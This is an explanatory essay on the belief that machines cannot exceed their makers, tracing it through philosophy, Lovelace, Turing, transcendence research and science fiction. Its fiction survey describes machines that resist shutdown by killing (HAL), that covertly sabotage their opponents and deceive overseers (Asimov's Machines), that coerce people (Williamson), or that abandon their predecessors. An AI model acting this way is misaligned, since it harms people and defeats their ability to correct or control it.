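# Why people believe machines cannot exceed their creators, and how science fiction has shaped that belief

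## What does it mean to say that a machine cannot exceed its creators?

Many people have the intuition that a made thing must be less than its maker, so a machine can never be more intelligent than the people who built it. The idea is far older than computers, but it now comes up mostly in arguments about whether people could build an artificial intelligence (AI) that outthinks them, and whether that AI could then build a better one.

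The technology writer Kevin Kelly described this intuition in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on his blog The Technium. Puppets cannot breathe and statues do not reproduce, so it seems natural that a creation would lack something its creator has. Kelly asked where the extra intelligence would come from if people were to build intelligences greater than their own: "Surely their smartness can't come from our relative dumbness, right?"

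Kelly also gave an everyday counterexample: schoolchildren hardly notice that their calculators are thousands of times better at arithmetic than they will ever be. A crane can also lift more than its engineers can, but few people would count lifting as a sign of intelligence. Arithmetic is harder to dismiss because people once earned a living by it. Someone who holds the intuition can still answer that the calculator only does quickly what its designers already knew how to do, or that arithmetic is one narrow skill among thousands. Both answers are reasonable, but each replaces the original belief with a different one.

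### Four separate claims

At least four beliefs go under the same words.

The *task claim* is that a machine cannot beat its designer at a given task. Calculators refute it, as does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and played far better than any of its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain how this was possible in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep Blue's programmers built a machine that did some of what they tried to do at the board, such as considering the ways a game might go, but faster and with fewer mistakes.

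The *originality claim* is that a machine cannot originate anything. Its classic form, Lovelace's objection, is named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace and holds that a computer does only what we know how to order it to do. Calculators don't refute this claim, because they outdo everyone at arithmetic without inventing anything. It is hard to agree on what would count as originating something. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a wholly new insight is "built of mundane parts". If so, no sharp line separates invention from clever recombination. If someone insists that originality requires something beyond anything a machine could be seen to do, no evidence could count against the claim, and that person is no longer making a prediction about machines.

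The *breadth claim* is that a machine cannot exceed people across nearly all intellectual work. Kelly leaned toward this view. He granted that calculators and chess programs could beat people at their particular tasks, but still called the hope of building a superior mind "an act of faith". When he wrote, Deep Blue was the one promising result he could find among many failures. His reading of the evidence is therefore badly out of date, but the position is coherent.

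The *runaway claim* is that a machine cannot start an accelerating chain in which each machine builds a better one. A person can reject the task claim and still hold this one. The philosopher David Thorstad comes close to this position. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but questions the rate of growth that is supposed to follow. He argues that advocates of a runaway chain have not given good enough reasons to expect one, not that it is physically impossible.

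Each of the claims about tasks, breadth and runaway growth implies the next. If no machine could beat its designer at anything, no machine could surpass people at nearly everything, and no chain of machines could far surpass them. The later claims don't imply the earlier ones. A calculator beats its designer at arithmetic, but this doesn't show whether runaway growth is possible, and a good argument against runaway growth doesn't rule out a machine that outperforms every living scientist. The originality claim is separate, and how much it limits a machine depends on how much intellectual work needs originality.

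### Superintelligence, self-improvement and explosion

A *superintelligence* is a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, so the breadth claim amounts to the belief that people cannot build one. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), an open call to prohibit its development, used a similar standard, a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Some definitions are less demanding. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, summarise a bill under which a system qualifies if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Two people could therefore agree about what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence.

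*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then does the same. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished it from two more limited processes. Some programs rewrite their own code without improving it, as computer viruses do to escape detection. Others tune themselves but soon run out of gains. In his example, a program that speeds up other programs is run on its own code and might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. A recursive self-improver would have to improve its ability to improve itself. Buying more memory for the system would not count, but a new kind of memory that the system designed would.

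By 2026 the companies building AI were using the term more strictly. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay, "When AI Builds Itself", that reserved the term for AI systems that design, build and train their own successors without humans driving each step (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that this had not yet happened, although Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Under the looser definition, which only requires the AI to help, something like it was already under way.

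An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, accelerating growth in machine intelligence driven by recursive self-improvement. The phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that would "far surpass" "any man however clever" in every kind of mental work. Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is itself mental work.

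"Explosion" also implies a speed. Thorstad calculated that a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% annual growth, or twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Most advocates have something faster in mind. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in under 18 months, and approaches infinity at the 18-month mark. Someone who thinks the twenty-year version likely and Bostrom's version absurd may or may not hold the runaway claim, depending on how fast they think growth must be to count as an explosion.

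### Training a system instead of writing it

Much of the dispute depends on how developers make modern AI, which differs from what most people think of as programming. In conventional software, a programmer writes out every instruction, and the program can do a task because somebody first worked out how to do it. In a 1950 passage that Hall quotes in a paper on self-improving AI, Alan Turing estimated that writing an intelligent program this way would take sixty people, working at his own pace, fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He suggested writing a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and educating it.

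Developers now do something closer to educating a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages. Engineers begin with a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined in layers. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. In pre-training, engineers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has to predict what comes next in a text. When it predicts wrongly, a learning algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

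Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a reward for good outputs and a penalty for bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects the judgement of human raters. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right, with no human example to copy. Throughout training, people choose the data, the rewards and the learning procedure, but they do not write the weights, which hold the system's skills.

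Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small, clear example of a machine using a method that no engineer designed. When a Claude model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the size of the answer, a second worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. The paper cautions that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation in a model, so this account is partial even for such an easy sum.

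Lovelace's objection fits this case badly, because no one knew how to order a machine to add this way, let alone did so. A defender can still reply that the skill came from people, through the text they wrote, and that a system built to imitate human writing will stop at the level of the writers.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that with a thought experiment. Tycho Brahe, a sixteenth-century astronomer, recorded the positions of Mars for years but never found the law behind them. Suppose that developers trained an AI to predict the next entry in his journal. Its score would keep rising as it understood planetary motion better, even well beyond Brahe's own understanding, because the entries depended on where Mars was and not on what Brahe knew about its motion. The example shows that learning to imitate a person's records does not limit an AI to that person's understanding. It does not show whether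 a given network would find the law. They note on the same page that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

### Who counts as the creator?

"Creator" is as ambiguous as "exceed". If it means one programmer, Deep Blue has already exceeded its creator at chess. If it means a team, the test is harder, because a company can build things that no employee could build alone, and a machine might beat each member of a team without beating the team. Systems trained on data have even more possible creators. The magazine Prospect observed that ChatGPT learned to write sonnets from Shakespeare and Donne, and learned much else from the public web, written by people who may not know that their work was used.

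*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model that learns from many experts can exceed them. A model h "transcends" the experts f₁ to fₖ whose behaviour it learned from if R(h) > max R(fᵢ), where R is the average score on some test. In other words, the model must score higher than the best expert. The paper also proves a limit that might support the intuition that machines cannot exceed their creators. If all the experts contribute equally on the same kinds of problem, a model that copies their mixture faithfully, mistakes included, can never transcend them, because an average cannot exceed its highest value.

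A small change in how the model is used removes that limit. A chess model assigns a probability to each possible move. Researchers can have it choose moves in proportion to those probabilities, or they can lower a setting called the temperature until it nearly always plays the most likely move. Lowering the temperature works like taking a majority vote among the players the model learned from. If weak players blunder in different ways, their votes are split among the bad moves, and the sound move gets the most votes.

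Zhang and colleagues trained models on online games between players rated no higher than a fixed cap, without giving the models the rules or any player's rating. At very low temperature, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. A third model, capped at 1500, did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data, as a voting explanation would predict.

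*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes besides voting. A model can learn to answer legal questions as lawyers do and questions about codes as cryptographers do, provided that experts mostly write about what they know. It can also combine a fact known only to one expert with a fact known only to another to answer a question that neither could.

One test of the voting route used a world of fictional facts and 100 simulated experts, each right about only a fifth of the facts. A model trained on what the experts wrote got more than 80% right. The model far exceeded each of its creators but fell short of what they jointly knew, since the chance that none of the 100 knew a given fact is about two in ten billion.

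The same distinction applies when "creator" means the human species. Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", one person at a time. The phrase "all humans" in the *Statement on Superintelligence* could mean each human or all of them working together, with their libraries and laboratories, and the second would be much harder to exceed.

Eventually the creator may not be human. If recursive self-improvement in the strict sense arrives, each new Claude could be the work of the version before it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). If machines cannot exceed their creators, no version could then exceed the last. A more concrete worry, even for people who do not share this intuition, is a shortage of training data. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, points out that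 developers now use human expertise to improve their training data, but that there is no such expertise to draw on above human level. AI systems would have to produce better data for themselves. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

Which creator matters, then, depends on which claim is in dispute.

| Claim | Content | Whose ability sets the supposed limit | What would refute it |
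|---|---|---|---|
| Task claim | No machine can beat its designer at a given task | The designer or design team | One machine that outperforms its designers at one task |
| Originality claim | No machine can originate anything | Everyone who supplied instructions or data | A result or method that nobody supplied, by a test agreed beforehand |
| Breadth claim | No machine can exceed people across nearly all intellectual work | The best individuals or, on a stricter reading, humanity together | A superintelligence |
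| Runaway claim | No machine can start an accelerating chain of better machines | The previous machine in the chain | Recursive self-improvement whose gains keep growing |

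## Where did the idea come from that a maker must be greater than what it makes?

Long before computers, philosophers held that an effect cannot contain more than its cause, a rule that applied to every kind of made thing. The rule went with the doctrine that being comes in degrees, which the philosopher Lawrence Nolan traces to Plato and Aristotle in *The Third Meditation*. Medieval thinkers ranked everything on a continuous scale from lifeless objects through plants, animals, humans and angels up to God. Whatever God makes ranks below God on this scale, and from there it is easy to suppose that whatever people make ranks below people.

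Probably few people who have this intuition today got it from reading metaphysics. But the old arguments give reasons for it that can be evaluated.

### Descartes's causal principle

The French philosopher René Descartes gave the rule its best-known form in his *Meditations* (1641). He argued that a cause, taken as a whole, must contain "at least as much reality" as its effect. Otherwise, the extra reality in the effect would have come from nothing, which he thought impossible. He concluded that the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect. Kelly was asking much the same thing when he asked where a machine's extra intelligence would come from.

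Descartes used the principle to prove that God exists. At that point in the book he doubts everything except his own mind and the ideas in it, so he has to start from an idea:

1. Things have different degrees of reality. God, an infinite substance, has the most. Finite substances, such as a mind or a stone, have less. Modes, meaning the states and properties of substances, such as a shape or a thought, have the least.
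2. An idea is only a mode of somebody's mind, but it also represents something. Descartes therefore ranks ideas a second time, by what they represent, and the idea of God comes out highest.
3. The cause of an idea must have at least as much actual reality as the idea represents.
4. Descartes is finite, so he could not have produced his idea of God by himself. Only an infinite being could have, so God exists.

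For Descartes, the idea of God is thus "the mark by which the craftsman makes himself known in his handiwork". He applied the principle to his own existence too. He thought his parents had prepared some matter for his mind to inhabit but had not produced him as a thinking thing.

The principle implies less about machines than it seems to. Nolan points out that Descartes's hierarchy has only three levels. A fool, a genius and a clock are all on the same level, so the principle, read this way, allows one finite thing to produce a cleverer one. Nolan also rejects the reading on which every property of an effect must already be in its cause, because Descartes held that a mind without a body could produce its own ideas of shape and motion. The cause must be at the right level, but it need not resemble the effect. Descartes did deny that a machine could think, but he did so because he held that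 mind and body are distinct kinds of thing, and concluded that "no body can think".

Descartes came closer to the modern intuition when he defended the principle against a Dutch theologian, Johannes Caterus. In *From Objection I (Caterus)*, the two disagreed about whether an idea needs a cause at all. Caterus thought that being represented in a mind is a mere label, and that labels need no cause. Descartes answered that if someone has in mind the design of a very intricate machine, it is fair to ask how it got there. Perhaps the person once saw such a machine, knows a lot of mechanics, or was clever enough to invent it. In every case, Descartes insisted, the cause must already contain all the intricacy of the design, either as such or in some higher form. He seems right that the design needs an explanation, but the example does not establish that the explanation must be at least as intricate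 as the design.

Other readers attacked the principle itself. Thomas Hobbes asked what it could mean for one thing to be more real than another. Descartes replied that a substance is more of a thing than a mode is, which he thought self-evident. This won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that reality comes in degrees. A second group of critics, whose objections appear with the *Meditations*, offered a counterexample: the sun, the rain and the earth are lifeless, yet they produce flies and plants. Descartes answered that our ignorance of how flies arise is no reason to doubt such an evident principle. The critics were wrong about flies, which hatch from eggs, but Descartes's answer would protect the principle from any counterexample.

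I think the most damaging objection came from the French priest and philosopher Pierre Gassendi, in Descartes's *Objections V and Replies*.

 

Gassendi granted that everything in a house was already in its materials, but he denied that it was also in the builder, who takes what the house needs from elsewhere and passes it on. Descartes replied that the form of a thing, the way its parts fit together, could never come from the materials and had to come from the maker. That is a fair answer for a builder who works from a plan, but less convincing for one who keeps trying arrangements until one works.

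Gassendi also attacked the phrase "in a higher form", which Descartes needed because God can make stones without being made of stone. Gassendi objected that to say a cause has a quality in a higher form is only to say that it lacks the quality but can produce it. If he is right, the principle rules out nothing. If an engineer built a machine more intelligent than herself, a defender of the principle could say that she had its intelligence in a higher form all along, since she was able to produce it. To rule out such a machine in advance, the defender would need an independent measure of what a cause contains, and Descartes offers only his ladder, which puts the engineer and the machine on the same rung.

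Descartes's example of heat has a similar problem. He thought that only something of at least the same order of perfection as heat could make a cold thing hot. Yet striking cold flint against cold steel produces hot sparks. The moving arm supplies the energy, so the sparks do not come from nothing, but neither the flint nor the steel was hot beforehand. "Nothing comes from nothing" can therefore be true even though effects have qualities that their causes lacked.

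In the same exchange with Gassendi, Descartes made an argument that helps the other side. Gassendi had claimed that the mind never invents an idea, because it only rearranges what the senses supply. Descartes answered that by this reasoning the sculptor Praxiteles never made a statue, because the marble did not come from within him, and Gassendi had not produced his objections, because he had learned the words from other people. Descartes's point was that a maker creates something new by how he puts the parts together. A language model also works with other people's words, so anyone who credits Praxiteles with his statues needs some further reason to say that the model can never make anything new.

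### Paley's watch and the golem

In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley argued that a stone found on a heath might have lain there for ever, but a watch must have had a maker, because its parts fit together for a purpose. That maker, he reasoned, must have understood the watch's construction and designed its use. Paley saw parts fitted to purposes in living things too, to a far greater degree, and concluded that God had designed them.

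Paley assumes that a product showing design must have had a designer who understood it beforehand. He also treats the intricacy of the product as a measure of the designer's mind, so he concludes that living things had a designer far greater than a watchmaker. Descartes had reasoned about his intricate machine in much the same way. But a designer can understand a thing without being able to outperform it, as a watchmaker can understand every part of a watch and still keep time much worse than it does.

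David Hume had already questioned whether we can judge a maker by the quality of its work in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). A fine ship might make us admire the genius of its carpenter, until we meet him and find a "stupid mechanic" who copied an art that others had slowly improved through trial and error. Many generations contributed to the ship's design, and none of them need have understood all of it. Darwin later explained how natural selection could produce complex living things without a designer.

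In his second chapter, Paley imagines that the watch contains a mould, or a set of lathes and files, with which it produces another watch like itself. He thought this should only increase our admiration for the original maker. He argued that the first watch makes the second only in the sense that a stream grinds corn, and nobody would say the stream built the mill. He could therefore accept a long line of machines making machines and still credit their design entirely to a mind outside the line. But his watch only copies itself. If the stream kept rebuilding the mill to grind better, it would be harder to deny the stream any credit for the design.

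Jewish tradition expressed a similar ranking in stories about the golem, an artificial man. In the Babylonian Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer, and tells him to return to dust. Just before this, Rava says that the righteous could create a world if they wished, but that sin separates people from God. People can create in this story, but not as well as God can, and the man Rava makes lacks speech. In the best-known later legend, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes a golem from clay to protect the city's Jews, and in some versions it runs wild until he stops it. That golem is stronger than Loew but never outthinks him. The created beings in the later works *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* can speak.

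### What Lovelace denied

Ada Lovelace made her remark about originality in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer designed by the English mathematician Charles Babbage. The engine would have taken its instructions from punched cards. L. F. Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, described it in French in 1842. Lovelace's English translation, *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, came out the next year with her long notes. Nobody built the engine at full scale, so the notes became the main record of what it could have done, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the creation of the 1843 notes*.

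Menabrea began by dividing mathematical work into the part that follows fixed rules, which a machine can do, and the part that needs reasoning, which he reserved for human understanding. Lovelace kept to this division in her *Notes by the Translator*. Her last note, Note G, sets out step by step how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many parts of mathematics. The note opens by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that people tend to overrate a new invention and then underrate it when it disappoints them.

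Ada Lovelace famously wrote that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could carry out any procedure that people "know how to order it to perform". She wrote that it could work through a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any truths, and that its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

She thought the engine could be useful for more than arithmetic. In Note A she suggested that if people could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form, the engine could write "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any length and complexity. She also expected that recasting mathematics to suit the engine would give new insight into the subject, though she called this effect indirect and somewhat speculative. She was describing one design and did not argue that no machine could ever originate anything.

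The remark about music makes her denial narrower than it first looks. The engine could compose a piece nobody had ever heard and, by her account, still originate nothing, presumably because people had supplied the rules of harmony and the procedure for using them. So "originate" must concern where the method came from, not just whether the result is new.

Lovelace's objection therefore supports the originality claim but not the task claim, since a machine can follow orders faster and more accurately than the people who gave them. It would support the breadth claim only if much intellectual work needed originality in her strict sense, and composing elaborate music apparently does not. It would support the runaway claim only if nobody could design a better machine without that kind of originality.

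### Turing's reply

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) answers nine objections to thinking machines, including Lovelace's. The theological objection is that God gives souls to people and not to machines. Turing replied that the builders of such a machine would usurp God's power no more than parents do when they have children. The tone is often playful. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction, said that Turing meant the paper less as a "penetrating contribution to philosophy" than as propaganda.

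Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's words implied only that the machines of her time gave no sign of being able to learn, not that no machine could. He added that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can learn, the Analytical Engine could have too. This reasoning is sound, but it leaves open whether any digital computer can originate anything.

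Turing next considered the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, admitting that this was largely because he calculated carelessly and forgot his assumptions. This is the weakest part of his reply, because something can surprise people without being original, as a roulette wheel does. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit. He answered that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book. He was right to object to the double standard, but this does not show that the machine originated anything, and Lovelace had never said that machines were predictable.

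Turing's explanation of why machines surprise us is much better. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Anyone who can multiply knows the rules that determine the product of two fifty-digit numbers, but still has to do the work to find it. Lovelace's Note G combines two separate claims, that the engine does only what people know how to order it to do and that it tells them only what they already know. Her own program could have followed every instruction and printed a Bernoulli number that no mathematician had ever calculated.

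A defender of Lovelace can answer that working out consequences is only labour, and that originality lies in choosing the premises or asking a new question. Turing thought this low opinion of such work came from the same mistake. His case is strong in mathematics, where a proof is a chain of consequences that can take centuries to find, but weaker in the natural sciences, where a new theory usually goes beyond what anyone could deduce from the existing data.

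In the last part of his reply, Turing drops the assumption that people must spell out what a machine does. He wanted to start with a simple, childlike program and educate it, partly by reward and punishment. The machine would become less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever came before a reward. Its teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas programmers in ordinary computing try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. It would be strange to say that a machine taught this way could do only what its teacher knew how to order.

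In 1950 Turing had little evidence for this. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Modern training has since supplied the evidence. For example, a Claude model learned a way of adding that no engineer had given it.

Learning machines refute the objection if "what we know how to order" means tasks that people know how to do themselves. People still order the learning procedure, but counting that changes what the objection means. The objection is then only that people set up the process, which is true of every learning machine and doesn't limit what the machine learns. Piano teachers also set the exercises, and some of their pupils end up playing far better than they do.

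The comparison is imperfect because a pupil arrives with a brain that the teacher did not make. How much this matters depends on how much a machine's designers have to build in before it can learn. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If he was right, the designers need to understand only that small mechanism. If they had to build in most of the intelligence by hand, Lovelace's objection would be much more convincing.

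Turing also considered a form of the objection in which a machine responds to an idea someone puts into it and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He compared this to an atomic pile below its critical size, where a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows. He suggested that most human minds are below the critical size, while a few can turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. He did not claim to have proved that it could, and called this part of his case "recitations tending to produce belief".

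## How has fiction imagined machines that surpass people?

Over the last two centuries, novelists, playwrights and film-makers have imagined artificial beings that, unlike the golem of Prague, surpass their makers in mind as well as body. Most of these stories follow one of three plots. In the first, servants revolt against the people who built them. In the second, machines take over from people without malice and often look after them. In the third, which is the rarest, machines outgrow people and lose interest in them.

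A writer who wants readers to believe in a machine that surpasses people usually has to explain where its abilities came from. The stories therefore contain a range of answers to Kelly's question, although they don't show that such machines are possible.

### Servants that revolt

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein makes a living being from parts he collects in dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses. He makes it about eight feet tall because smaller parts would slow him down, so its great strength comes partly from his haste. The creature can also move faster and bear more cold than any man. "Thou hast made me more powerful than thyself," it tells Frankenstein. Its mind is quick but human. It learns to talk by watching a family through a crack in a wall, and it reads *Paradise Lost*.

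Frankenstein abandons his creature at once, and nearly everyone else recoils from him. In revenge, the creature kills Frankenstein's brother. Frankenstein later starts to make him a mate but tears her apart, afraid that the pair would found "a race of devils". The creature then kills Frankenstein's best friend and bride, and Frankenstein dies in the Arctic while hunting him. Many later writers took up Frankenstein's fear that creations might multiply without their makers.

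The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), taking it from a Czech word for forced labour. His Robots are workers made of artificial living matter, not metal. The engineer who designed them left out everything a worker doesn't need, including the enjoyment of music. The Robots are stronger and cheaper than human workers and can recite an encyclopaedia from memory. But the factory's director says they never think of anything new, which is close to what Lovelace had said of the Analytical Engine.

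Robots soon do so much of the world's work that people stop having children. Universities petition for fewer Robots, but nobody closes the factory because the shareholders refuse and governments want more Robots for their armies, according to a speech quoted in *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020), a survey of AI in science fiction.

The Robots revolt after the factory's physiologist makes a few hundred of them more like people. They kill every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They have defeated their makers, but then find that they cannot make more Robots, because the only copy of the formula has burned and neither they nor the builder can work it out again. At the end two Robots fall in love, so Robots may be able to reproduce without the formula.

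A rebellious machine can even be worse than its maker at the one thing it was built to do. In Ambrose Bierce's 1890s story "Moxon's Master", an automatic chess player strangles its inventor for checkmating it, according to *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962). The rebels in all these stories win by strength or numbers, not by thinking better, so people can enjoy the stories and still believe that a made mind must be less than its maker's.

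### Butler's evolving machines

Long before Čapek, Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) gave a more interesting account of how machines might surpass people. Butler was an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, and Taylor and Dorin recount that he read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. A Christchurch newspaper printed his argument as a letter signed "Cellarius".

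Butler treated the lever as the ancestor of all machines and compared it with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of its time, to show that machines had developed far faster than animals ever had. He argued that human use does for machines what natural selection does for living things, because people keep and improve the designs that serve them. As evidence that machines descend from earlier ones, he pointed to the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe, a remnant of a broad foot that had once kept hot pipes from marking the table.

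People were also making machines better at regulating themselves, and Butler expected this ability to become for machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He concluded that machines would eventually rule the earth and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat people kindly, he thought, because they would depend on people for feeding and repair.

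In this argument, people can produce a superior machine by repeatedly choosing a slightly better engine, without having to design one. A farmer can similarly breed faster horses without being able to run fast or knowing what makes a horse fast.

Butler thought machines would end up in charge even if people kept only the ones that served them, because people were coming to depend on machines and more and more people spent their lives tending them. He called on his readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they could not, they were already slaves. He was at least half joking, but people could lose control through this kind of dependence even if the machines had no intelligence.

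Butler was less sure about reproduction. In the letter he says people will always have to deliver the machines' young, but he soon allows that machines may develop reproductive organs of their own. Writers had long joked about machines reproducing. In 1683 the French academic Fontenelle remarked that a male and a female dog will eventually produce a third, while two watches can lie side by side all their lives and never produce another. *Animals and Machines*, a history of such ideas, credits Butler with the step from Paley's self-copying watch to machines that change from one generation to the next.

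In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler gives the argument to a philosopher in an imaginary country. The philosopher's warning so alarms his fellow citizens that they destroy every machine less than 271 years old. When critics object that machines cannot reproduce, he answers that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. He adds that few creatures directly produce another of their own kind; a butterfly, for example, lays an egg rather than another butterfly.

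A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are only extra limbs, which make people more capable instead of replacing them. Butler had taken this view in another newspaper article, and he wrote that it eventually led him to the theory in his later book *Life and Habit*. Because he argued both sides, it is hard to say how far he believed his own warning. Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes the warning seriously. It is set long after the "Butlerian Jihad", a crusade against thinking machines that Sci Phi Journal traces to *Erewhon*.

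### Machines that build better machines

People choose every improvement in Butler's letter, but in John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) the machines make the improvements themselves. By 2538 they do all the necessary work, and the human population has fallen from almost ten billion to two million. Then alien invaders arrive with a beam that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed.

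The machines are loyal and try to save their makers. They build a new brain, F-1, and fill it with the results of seven centuries of research by people and machines. Roal, one of the last human scientists, has a half-formed idea about the hydrogen atom. F-1 follows it up and builds a better machine, F-2, but wrecks its own generators in the process. F-2 decides not to repair F-1 because "my type is better".

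F-2 discovers how to block the beam, but too late to protect more than two people. It then makes a being of pure force, which tells F-2, "You, of matter, are inefficient," and attacks. F-2 destroys this being and tries again. The next one is gentler and sends the invaders home without killing them. Humanity still dies out, and Roal accepts this calmly, calling man a parasite and the machines his children.

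Campbell described recursive self-improvement 33 years before Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine. He also explains reasonably well where the extra ability comes from. F-1 combines knowledge that no single person or machine had before, and machines can redesign themselves overnight while people need thousands of years to change, but F-1 still needs Roal's intuition to get started. Campbell also noticed a problem that later worried AI researchers. F-2 is far more capable than any human, yet its first attempt at a successor tries to kill it.

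### Asimov's loyal robots

Campbell was 22 when he published the story, according to Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*. He later edited *Astounding*, the magazine that printed most of Isaac Asimov's early robot stories. Asimov had grown tired of stories about robots that destroy their creators, and he called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex. He thought engineers would build safeguards into robots, as they put handles on knives. His safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

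"Reason" (1941), by Isaac Asimov, makes fun of the belief that machines cannot exceed their creators. Two engineers on a space station assemble a robot called QT-1, or Cutie, who refuses to believe that they made him. Cutie starts from the fact that he thinks and therefore exists, and one of the engineers calls him a robot Descartes. People are soft and weak and have to sleep, Cutie argues, while he is strong and never tires. Since "no being can create another being superior to itself", he concludes that his maker must be something greater than people, and decides that it was the station's energy converter.

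The engineers try to refute Cutie by assembling another robot in front of him. He replies that they have only put together parts that his Master created. Anyone who believes firmly enough that a machine cannot exceed its creator can argue the same way, by supposing a greater creator whenever the visible one seems inadequate. The engineers never change Cutie's mind, but he runs the station better than they could, so they decide that his beliefs don't matter.

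Asimov gave a serious account of the same subject in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where four great Machines manage the world's economy. Mathematicians arrived at the Machines in ten steps, using each brain they designed to help calculate a more complicated one. The small mistakes the Machines appear to make turn out to be deliberate. They are quietly ruining the careers of people who oppose them, because they have concluded that humanity would come to harm without the Machines. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, thinks this is wonderful, while the head of the world government finds it horrible.

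Jack Williamson had already written a nightmare version in "With Folded Hands" (1947), where machines ordered "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" guard people so thoroughly that they interfere with everything people do. They lobotomise anyone who resists, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI. Williamson's machines are as benevolent as Asimov's, but their designer did not foresee how much the order to guard people would allow them to do.

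Ascher found that by 1962 machine revolt was no longer a major theme in fiction about computers, and she gave Asimov's laws part of the credit. More of the stories in her survey had the message that creative work and decisions belong to people. In one, a young man comes home from studying computers on Earth and tells his neighbours that a computer "only knows what's fed to it". Science fiction has therefore spread Lovelace's objection as well as stories of machines that defy it.

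### Computers that take control

The most famous superior machine of the 1960s was HAL 9000, a computer with no body of its own. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. He reports a fault that the crew cannot find. When he reads their lips and learns that they may disconnect him, he kills four of the five, and the last man shuts him down. In Clarke's novel, HAL breaks down because he was built to give accurate information but ordered to hide the purpose of the mission.

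Kubrick consulted I. J. Good while making the film, according to The Guardian's 2009 obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*. The Chessprogramming wiki names a second adviser, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The obituary does not record what Good told Kubrick, so Good may not have influenced HAL's crimes. His influence on the novel is clearer. *Irving John (Jack) Good*, a profile on a computing history site, points out that Clarke used both men's names to explain how HAL thinks. In the novel, Minsky and Good show how to grow an artificial brain by a process much like the development of a human one. Nobody knows the exact details of any resulting brain, which is largely true of the networks developers train today.

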